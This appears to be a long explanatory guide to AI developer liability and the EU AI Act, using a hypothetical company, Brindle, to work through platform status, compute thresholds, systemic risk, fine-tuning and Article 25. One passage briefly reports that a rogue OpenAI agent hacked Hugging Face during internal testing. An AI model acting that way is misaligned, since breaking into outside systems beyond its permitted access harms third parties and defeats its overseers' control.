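Some companies really are intermediaries. The UK judges in the Uber case contrasted Uber with a typical hotel-booking site. Hotels on such a site set their own prices and decide what rooms and service to offer. The site publishes ratings to help customers choose, whereas Uber used ratings to manage its drivers. Guests and hotels can also arrange later bookings directly with each other.

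Making such companies liable for everything their users do could put them out of business. Suppose a website carries ten million advertisements a year and earns €1 from each. If one in 10,000 leads to a successful claim for €20,000, the website owes €20 million on an income of €10 million. It would have to charge much more, refuse most advertisers or shut down. Lawmakers had this danger in mind when they protected intermediaries through laws such as Section 230 in the US and the hosting rules now in the EU's DSA.

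Companies facing such claims may also remove lawful material to be safe. Critics of the Russmedia judgment object that a website cannot find sensitive advertisements without checking every advertisement, which is expensive and intrusive.

These arguments are strong when the company cannot foresee a harm or prevent it at a reasonable cost. They are much weaker when the company's own design causes the harm. The website in the example did not write the advertisements, so it could not have written safer ones.

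### Five questions to ask

The cases suggest five questions that can be put to any company that calls itself a platform.

1. **Who sets the terms and the price?** Find out who can change the price, and what happens to a supplier who ignores the company's suggestion. This counted heavily against Uber and in favour of Airbnb.
2. **Who selects?** Look at who decides which suppliers may take part, and which one a customer gets. Uber sent the nearest driver, while a hotel site offers a choice.
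3. **Who creates what the customer receives?** The hotel decides what its rooms are like. Uber's drivers provided the ride, but Uber defined the service so tightly that one driver could replace another.
4. **Who can prevent harm?** Ask what the company knew, what it could check and what it could stop. This mattered most in *Oberdorf*, and the duties in the Russmedia judgment also depend on what a website can check before it publishes.
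5. **Who profits?** Follow the payment from the customer to everyone who takes a share. This is the weakest of the five as evidence, since Airbnb took a commission on bookings and still kept its label.

The answers that matter depend on the law in question. The usual mistake is to count them, as if four out of five made a company liable, without identifying the words of the statute that make each one relevant. The Texas court focused on ownership, which is not on the list, and Russmedia lost even though it did not set the price of what its users advertised.

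### How far the comparison fits an AI model

Uber, Airbnb and Amazon all gave customers access to goods or services that someone else supplied. A chatbot's developer usually has no such supplier, because its own model writes the answers. "Decisive influence" is a test for whether to attribute another person's service to the company, and here there is no driver or host. Brindle's claim to be only a platform is therefore weaker than Uber's was.

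Brindle could reply that the user writes the prompt, and that a different prompt would have produced a different answer. This is true, but choosing what to ask for doesn't make the user the author of the answer, just as choosing the destination doesn't make a taxi passenger the driver. The argument is stronger when the user also supplies the harmful content, for example by pasting in a false accusation and asking for a translation.

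A second reply is that Brindle cannot predict individual answers. Uber could set exact fares, while Brindle can only make some kinds of answer more or less likely. This difference may matter when a court asks whether Brindle was careless, but it does little to support calling Brindle a platform, because an answer does not become someone else's work by being unpredictable. Uber did not drive the cars either, and the courts looked at its control over the conditions of the service as a whole.

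Brindle might also say that the model's answers are in some sense other people's, because it learned from their writing. But those people did not choose to answer the user, and usually nobody can trace a sentence of the answer to one of them. Quoting a web page and linking to it is closer to what an intermediary does.

### Brindle's chatbot and its store of bots

The comparison with Uber and Airbnb fits better for the bots that Brindle's users make. Suppose a maker writes a bot's instructions, name and description. Brindle reviews every bot before listing it, charges subscribers €5 a month and keeps 30%. One debt-advice bot has 2,000 subscribers, who pay €10,000 a month in total. Brindle keeps €3,000 and the maker receives €7,000.

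| Question | Brindle's own chatbot | The debt bot in Brindle's store |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms and the price? | Brindle | Brindle |
| Who selects? | Brindle chooses the model and its instructions | Brindle admits the bot; the subscriber chooses it |
| Who creates? | Brindle's model writes the answers, in response to the user's prompts | The maker writes the instructions and description; Brindle's model writes the answers |
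| Who can prevent harm? | Brindle, through training, filters and testing | Both: the maker can change the instructions, and Brindle can change the model or remove the bot |
| Who profits? | Brindle | The maker takes 70% and Brindle 30% |

Brindle has almost no basis for calling its own chatbot a "platform". The store is a harder case, because each bot contains material from two sources. The maker supplies the bot's description in the store, and for that text Brindle is in much the same position as a website that carries other people's advertisements. Brindle's model generates the bot's answers, under instructions that the maker wrote.

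If the debt bot tells a subscriber to ignore a court summons and the subscriber loses the case, the first thing to obtain is the maker's instructions. If the maker instructed the bot to dismiss letters from courts, the harmful idea came from the maker, and Brindle can argue that it was only the host. Brindle's review of the bot weakens that argument, because it gave Brindle a chance to notice the problem. If the instructions were sensible and the model made up the advice, Brindle cannot point to anything harmful that the maker supplied.

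To help tell these situations apart, an investigator can ask the same version of the model the subscriber's question many times, with and without the maker's instructions. If the bad advice appears in 30 of 100 answers with the instructions and in none of 100 without them, the instructions probably contributed, but they probably didn't if it appears about equally often either way. Even then, the maker may be liable to the subscriber, for instance for offering debt advice without testing the bot. In the AlienChat case, using another company's model was not a defence.

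Brindle could make the store more like Airbnb by letting makers set their own prices and admitting every lawful bot. It would then have a better claim to be an intermediary for the makers' descriptions and instructions, but its model would still write every reply.

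## Deciding who is a model provider, system provider or deployer under the EU AI Act

After comparing a company's label with its conduct, the next step is to match the facts to the EU AI Act's own categories. One company can be a model provider, a system provider and a deployer at once, with separate duties in each role. Before these categories were settled, developers and governments disagreed for years about whether the maker of a model should have any duties.

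### The dispute over regulating models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It classed software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters, regardless of the technology behind them. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, links the later addition of such rules to the rapid spread of generative AI.

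Under a law that regulated AI by its use, the developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it had no regulated use of its own. OpenAI argued this in its 2022 paper to EU officials, writing that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put its capabilities to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google similarly wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that chose to apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that built general-purpose systems.

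The companies' argument had some merit, because the same error can be harmless in a poem and dangerous in a medical record. But if 1,000 firms build on a model with a hidden flaw, each has to find it separately, while the developer could have tested for it once.

In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed duties for providers of general-purpose AI that could be put to high-risk uses. The proposal would have let a provider avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for every provider of a "foundation model", roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model.

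In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, not in the underlying technology. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. The obvious weakness of this proposal was that developers would at first face no penalties for breaking a code. France and Germany also had model developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American companies.

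The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the final Act places basic duties on providers of general-purpose models and further duties on providers of the most capable ones. It keeps codes of practice, but as a way to show compliance with binding duties that the Commission can enforce with fines. The Act leaves out the Council's exclusion clause for models, so a developer cannot avoid a model provider's duties by telling customers not to use the model for anything high-risk.

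According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the "user" in the Act's first draft became the "deployer", and "downstream provider" appeared only in the final text. Commentary written before 2024 may therefore use outdated terms for a company's role.

### Is it a general-purpose AI model?

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must have "significant generality" and perform many tasks competently. The definition applies whether the developer sells access to the model or lets people download it.

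The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model sets no compute threshold, so the European Commission supplied one in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation.

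The compute threshold is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech could exceed it and still be too narrow to qualify, while a smaller model could qualify if it is good at many tasks. The Commission's preliminary guidelines of April 2025 set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, and articles from that spring still give this lower figure. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a compact version of a larger model still counts if the larger model met the test.

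A developer can estimate a model's training computation from the hardware used or the model's design, and an outsider with the same facts can check the estimate.

- **Hardware:** multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, by each chip's maximum operations per second, and by the share of that maximum actually achieved. Suppose Brindle used 10,000 chips for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days), and each could do 10¹⁵ operations per second but averaged 40% of that. The total is 10⁴ × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
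- **Design:** for common types of language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training text. If Brindle's model has 400 billion parameters and learned from 16.7 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.67 × 10¹³), or again about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the two results differ by a factor of ten, at least one of the inputs is probably wrong or incomplete. Brindle's results agree, and the total is 400 times the Commission's threshold. Brindle's model writes text and handles many kinds of task, so it is a general-purpose AI model.

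### Does the Act presume systemic risk?

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classifies models with these capabilities as having systemic risk. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu reported an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above this threshold.

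Under Recital 111 of the Act, the compute total includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning before release. A company that counts only its main run can therefore wrongly conclude that its model is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If that run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later training added 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and reach. The Act presumes a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

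Brindle's total is four times the threshold, so the presumption applies. The number of customers who use the model for trivial tasks is irrelevant at this step.

### Who placed it on the market, and under what name?

A company that develops a model becomes its provider only by placing it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission counts supplying it through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains the model. The Act's scope, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers whether they are established inside or outside the EU.

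In some cases involving two companies, the provider is the one that sells the model under its own name. If Brindle had paid a contractor to train the model and then sold it as "Brindle", Brindle would be the provider, but the contractor would be the provider if it had sold the model under its own brand. The evidence is on the download page, in the technical documentation and in the contract between the two companies.

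A developer may also say that it does not offer its model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if that exclusion is clear and another company builds the model into an application for the EU market, the second company counts as the model's provider. An application firm can therefore take on a model provider's duties without having trained any model, so it should check the model's licence for such an exclusion.

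### Is the company also a system provider or a deployer?

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main roles in the Act's definitions: providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers, and the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU.

A developer that releases a chatbot built on its own model is the provider of both the model and the system, because releasing the chatbot also counts as placing the model on the market. This applies even if the developer says it sold only the chatbot.

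Engineers often say that a company "deploys" a model when it releases the model to customers, but under the Act that company is usually a provider. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the finished system for work, such as a hospital that gives its doctors an AI note-taker. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash at home is not a deployer, because that use is personal.

The European Commission lists the duties of model providers. For systems, many of the duties depend on the use.

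| Role | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; give information to firms that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere | Since 2 August 2025, but by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market on that date |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of the above; test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft | As above |
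| Provider of an AI system | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI; mark generated content; meet safety and documentation rules if the system is high-risk | Since August 2026 for most transparency duties; from December 2027 or later for high-risk systems |
| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes and emotion recognition; follow the instructions and supervise the system if it is high-risk | As for system providers |

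System providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Four claims that developers make about themselves

A developer applies much of this test to itself before any authority is involved. Four of its claims can remove duties or delay them.

**"We have not reached the threshold."** The duty to notify begins when the model passes the threshold or when the developer knows that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the explanation that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computation in advance. Brindle would have known from its plan that training would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its two-week notification period began before training ended. An investigator should ask when the computing budget was set, since a notification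 two weeks after the launch may be months late.

**"Our model is large but poses no systemic risk."** Brindle could support this claim most directly by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and could compare the model's results with those of the most advanced models on the same tests. Those models keep improving, so this argument may become easier to make for an older model even though the threshold stays the same. Calling the model "a simple assistant for small firms" would not help, because that describes its customers, not its capabilities.

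A provider still owes the additional duties while the Commission considers its argument. Suppose Brindle's model passed the threshold on 1 March and the Commission replied on 1 June. Brindle would owe the duties from 1 March, and they would end when it received the reply only if the Commission had accepted its argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but according to the European Commission's edition of Article 52, its reasons must have arisen since the decision.

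**"Our model is open source."** The open-source exemption removes the duties to keep documentation for the authorities, give information to downstream firms and appoint an EU representative. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it without payment, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use.

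A model does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to ask for permission. Many companies call such models "open" because anyone can download them, but reading the licence is usually enough to find the mistake. Brindle could not use the exemption even with a qualifying licence, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

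The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) sets three conditions for a company to claim that it only uses a model itself. The company must use the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. The use must not affect people's rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk.

If Brindle trained a second model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and used it only to sort its own technical notes, the claim would probably succeed. If the same model ranked Brindle's job applicants, the claim would fail because the ranking affects their rights. It would also fail if the model checked every answer the public chatbot gave, because the checking would be essential to a service for others.

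The Act is less clear about a very capable model that its developer has not released. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. A developer could rely on this exclusion even if thousands of its employees used the model every day. However, Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the duty to notify can begin during training. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

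The question became practical in the summer of 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If a model causes harm outside the company during an internal test, its developer may say it was still in development. The Commission would then need to know who was using the model, for what work, and whether customers were already receiving any of the results.

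### Who can correct a wrong classification

The Commission supervises model providers through its AI Office, and national authorities have no separate power to supervise them. But others can report errors to the Commission. The scientific panel can send alerts, and downstream providers can file complaints. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* also mentions a tool for whistleblowers. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

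The European Commission can check a developer's claims by examining the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the parameters, the source code and the computers that run the model, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot see what the examiners are testing. It can also appoint independent experts to examine the model.

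In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Otherwise it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission can reopen a case if it closed it on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

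The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Brindle's turnover were €400 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% would be only €12 million. If its turnover were €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to the model or ignoring an order. A developer that falsely classifies itself can therefore be fined both for the duties it neglected and for giving the Commission misleading answers.

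### The position at the end of 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the duties of model providers, the 10²⁵ threshold or the notification procedure.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for model providers began |
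| 2 August 2026 | The Commission could enforce those duties with fines; transparency rules for systems began |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market before August had to mark generated content; the ban on sexual images without consent began |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems begin, in two stages |

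The Omnibus also changed who supervises AI systems. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model inside it. Exceptions include products under EU safety laws and some systems used by police and banks. The AI Office is also responsible for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities generally still supervise other systems.

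For systems under its supervision, the AI Office can inspect business premises, question staff, seal records and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Brindle, with a yearly turnover of €400 million, would pay up to about €55,000 a day.

The 10²³ figure is easier to change than the 10²⁵ one. It comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding and which the Commission can revise without new legislation, so anyone relying on it should check for a later version. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold only through a formal legal act, to which Parliament or the Council can object.

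Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 and describes two sets of questions, one about safety and the other about copyright and transparency.

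When asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the incidents as the first real test of the rules. The Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

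These steps were requests, questions and warnings, not fines. Staffing may be one limit on what the Commission can do next. Stan reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. If the blog's count is right, that is roughly one person for each company that received a request, so a developer that misclassifies itself could go unnoticed for some time, particularly if it is small.

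### The roles around Brindle

Brindle is the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, because it trained the model, sells access to it under its own name and has not successfully rebutted the presumption of systemic risk. If it released the model in March 2026, it cannot use the longer deadline for older models. The other roles depend on what each party does with the model.

| Party and activity | Role under the Act | Main supervisor |
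|---|---|---|
| Brindle sells access to its model | Model provider, with systemic-risk duties | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Brindle offers its chatbot to the public | System provider | AI Office |
| Brindle's support staff use the chatbot to answer customers | Deployer | AI Office |
| The hospital-software firm sells an application built on the model | System provider, and a downstream provider | National authority |
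| A hospital uses that application | Deployer | National authority |
| A patient uses Brindle's chatbot at home | None | None |

The hospital-software firm's fine-tuning does not by itself make the firm a model provider, because it used far less than one-third of the original training computation, the guidelines' threshold for becoming one. The firm is entitled to Brindle's documentation and can complain to the Commission if Brindle refuses to supply it. Even if Brindle's contract calls the firm "solely responsible" for its application, Brindle must still provide the documentation.

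The makers of bots in Brindle's store are harder to classify. The maker of the debt-advice bot wrote its instructions, named it and earns €7,000 a month from it, which supports treating the maker as the provider of an AI system. But Brindle supplies the model, the interface and the computers, so the bot could also be seen as Brindle's own chatbot with different settings. The best evidence would be whose name subscribers see and how much the maker can change. A maker who connects the bot to a database of court deadlines and sells it under their own brand looks much more like a provider than one who only enters two sentences in a form.

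## Deciding when adapting a model makes a company responsible for it

Under the EU AI Act, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model, sells it under a new name or puts it to a new use may take over duties that began with the original developer. The Act treats changes to a model separately from changes to a system, so the first step is to determine whether the company changed the model's parameters or only the software around them. Giving a system a new purpose can make a company take on duties even without any technical change.

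### The one-third rule for models

Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify how big the change must be before the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than one third as much computation as the original training.

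The threshold is a fraction because a fixed number would affect large and small models differently. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a company that uses a third of the original computation has trained the model on about a third as much data as its developer did.

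The Commission expects a modification of this size to change what authorities and downstream firms need to know. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions. If the original model had systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

Sometimes the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training took. The guidelines then supply a substitute.

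| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold for becoming a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training computation, or enough to estimate it | One third of that figure |
| Not the computation, but that the model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Not the computation, and the model does not have systemic risk | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

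The substitute thresholds are usually stricter than thresholds based on the original model's actual compute. If a company used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify Brindle's model, that would exceed the substitute for models with systemic risk but be well below one third of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Brindle used. The company should therefore ask Brindle how much compute it used and keep the answer.

A modifier that becomes a provider has narrower duties than the original developer. Its documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary need only cover the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original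 developer may still have its own duties.

### The hospital-software firm's fine-tuning

The hospital-software firm does not become a model provider under the one-third rule. The threshold is one third of Brindle's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and the firm used 10²¹, which is 0.0075% of that. If Brindle had refused to disclose its figure, the firm would still have reached only 0.03% of the substitute threshold.

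At six operations per parameter for each token, 10²¹ FLOP is still enough to train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 417 million tokens, or roughly 830,000 medical notes of 500 tokens each. If those notes came from a hospital that under-recorded pain in some patients, the model could learn to do the same.

Where the training took place also matters. Some developers let customers upload examples through a programming interface to fine-tune a model, then run the training on their own computers. The Commission says control over the model's parameters may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If Brindle ran the training and kept the parameters, there is a good argument that Brindle modified its own model. Further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and does not create a new provider. The contract should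 show who can copy, test and delete the fine-tuned version.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, advises firms that remain below the threshold to record why. For the hospital-software firm, a useful record would include Brindle's figure and its source, the firm's own figure, the ratio between them, and test results before and after the fine-tuning. The record would not protect the firm from a patient's lawsuit, because the guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to liability law.

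### Repeated small changes

Suppose a company modifies Brindle's model four times, using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time. Each modification uses less than the threshold of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they use 1.6 × 10²⁵. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether to combine the compute from separate modifications. It advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act counts compute from all stages of training toward the original model's total.

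Adding the stages together is the better reading. The underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly, and doing the work in four stages does not make the change smaller. Counting each stage separately would also let a company avoid the rule by splitting one large training run into several. The choice makes no practical difference to the hospital-software firm, which would have to repeat its fine-tuning more than 13,000 times to reach the threshold.

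### Who answers for changes below the threshold

When a modification is too small to make the modifier a new provider, the guidelines do not specify who must document it. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the original provider. But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider anything, so the original provider may not know what to document.

Orrick suggests that developers solve this by contract. A developer can require customers to report modifications, supply documentation, accept audits and cover any fine that their breach causes. It can also limit which modifications it allows. These terms are harder to use for an open-source model, because a developer that restricts modification too much can lose the Act's open-source exemption.

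Orrick also thinks that a customer becomes the provider if it puts the modified model on the market under its own name, however small the change. But CMS concludes that a company in its example, which lightly fine-tunes a model and offers a chatbot under its own brand, provides only the system. Both views can be right if Orrick means a brand on the model and CMS means a brand on an application. The hospital-software firm's name is on an application. If it began selling other developers access to its fine-tuned model as "Ward-1", it would become a model provider on Orrick's view. That view is open to challenge, because under the guidelines a modifier becomes a provider only through a significant change to the model. A firm planning such a sale should agree with Brindle beforehand on who will do the documentation.

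### Is one third the right threshold?

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A five-person company that adapts a model for dentists, for example, has no access to the original training data and probably cannot afford to test the model for systemic risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, but expects the rule to matter more as modifiers use more computation.

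This argument is strong for models with systemic risk, because anyone who becomes the provider of one takes on the additional safety duties. It is weaker for other models, because the modifier would mainly have to describe its change and its own data, which a small company could do.

The main objection is that computation measures how much training a company did, not how much the model's behaviour changed. The Commission itself calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Small fine-tunes have greatly changed models' behaviour in experiments, and removing a safety filter uses no training computation.

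Regulators could instead use a test based on the model's behaviour. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests criteria for judging changes to high-risk systems that could be adapted for models. They include new functions that create or increase risks, and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. The drawback is that someone has to test the model before and after the change and decide which differences are significant. Competent testers might disagree about that, whereas the computation test only requires dividing one known figure by another.

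The one-third rule is therefore useful for sorting many modifications quickly, but it is poor evidence that a particular modification is harmless. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", and their test is whether the model changed significantly. The FAQ is less carefully worded and describes exceeding one third as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. A company that quotes the FAQ to show that a small modification cannot make it a provider has overlooked the test in the guidelines.

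### Changing a system

Article 25 of the AI Act decides when responsibility for a high-risk system passes to another company. It will apply from the same dates as the other high-risk rules. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, gives three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider:

- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.** The two companies may agree in a contract to divide the obligations differently.
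- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system**, and the system remains high-risk.
- **It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk**, so that the system becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

The hospital-software firm built its own application on Brindle's model, which is not yet a system. That makes the firm the application's provider from the start, regardless of Article 25. Article 25 can make another organisation the provider if it changes the finished application. Suppose the firm sells the application for summarising notes, and a hospital adapts it to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The hospital becomes the provider of the adapted system, even though it has never trained a model.

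Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if that assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

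Schnurr illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for junior shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on newer applications or lowers the shortlist score on a settings page, though either could change who gets an interview.

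The original assessment is therefore the first document to request. Providers have some freedom in how broadly they write it, and a change they planned for and assessed at the start does not count as substantial later. An investigator should check whether the provider tested the planned change or only mentioned it in the assessment.

**When a new purpose is hard to see.** A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general chatbot system, and has it rank CVs, clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds the case less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some in human resources use it to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, and suppliers of general-purpose systems have an interest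 in this question. The concern is still reasonable, since a company cannot prepare a conformity assessment for every use its staff might think of.

In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second that uses those scores to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate. The alarms may now work worse, because their provider tested them with the old scores. Neither system has been substantially modified, so nobody becomes a new provider under Article 25. After an accident, the update history of every connected system is worth checking, including the one that failed.

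AI agents make such cases harder to decide. An agent that can use a company's software might start sorting job applications as part of a broader task, even though no one chose that purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes clearly separated roles and fairly stable risks, and that neither assumption fits agents well. Schnurr likewise thinks the rule on changed purposes does not suit a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and asks for further guidance.

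Under the 2026 amendments, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them. According to the European Parliament and Council, this exemption lasts only as long as the design stays the same, so the full set of rules applies after a significant redesign.

### What the original provider still owes

When a company becomes the new provider under Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still share its documentation and known failure modes with the new provider, and give it the technical access needed for testing. In the hospital example, if the software firm knew that the application often missed drug allergies, it would have to tell the hospital.

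The exemption for providers that clearly rule out high-risk use is awkwardly worded. It says that "this paragraph" does not apply, but the same paragraph also releases the original provider from its role. Under a literal reading, a company that uses the exemption might lose that release. The rest of the exemption mentions only cooperation and documentation, so the lawmakers probably meant to remove only those duties.

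Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, including the supplier of the model, and the exemption does not affect this requirement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools do not need one, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models do, even if the model is open source. Brindle would therefore need such an agreement with the hospital-software firm if the firm's application is high-risk. A ban in Brindle's terms on high-risk uses of its chatbot would not replace the agreement.

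### When the developer excludes the EU market

A company that brings another developer's model to the EU can become the model's provider if the developer clearly excluded the EU market. The result also depends on where the developer first supplied the model. For example, if a Canadian developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and clearly excludes the EU market, a travel company that builds the model into an app and sells the app in the EU can become the model's provider.

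| Where the developer first supplied the model | What its terms provide about the EU | Model provider once the app is on sale in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU | Anything | The developer |
| Outside the EU | Nothing, or something vague | The developer |
| Outside the EU | A clear and unequivocal ban on distribution and use there, including inside other companies' systems | The travel company |

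In the last case, the travel company would have to document training that someone else carried out and, because the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, meet the duties for systemic risk. The guidelines limit a modifier's duties to its modification, but they set no such limit for a company that becomes a provider in this way. Unless the developer agrees to cooperate, a different model is the safer choice.

The developer's conduct should match its exclusion. A statement such as "not intended for European users" is hard to call unequivocal if the developer also quotes prices in euros and supports customers in Paris. Brindle could not use an exclusion, because it already offers its model and chatbot in the EU.

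### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Brindle's model, at 4 × 10²⁵ operations, would cross the threshold only if Brindle added more than 6 × 10²⁵ operations of further training.

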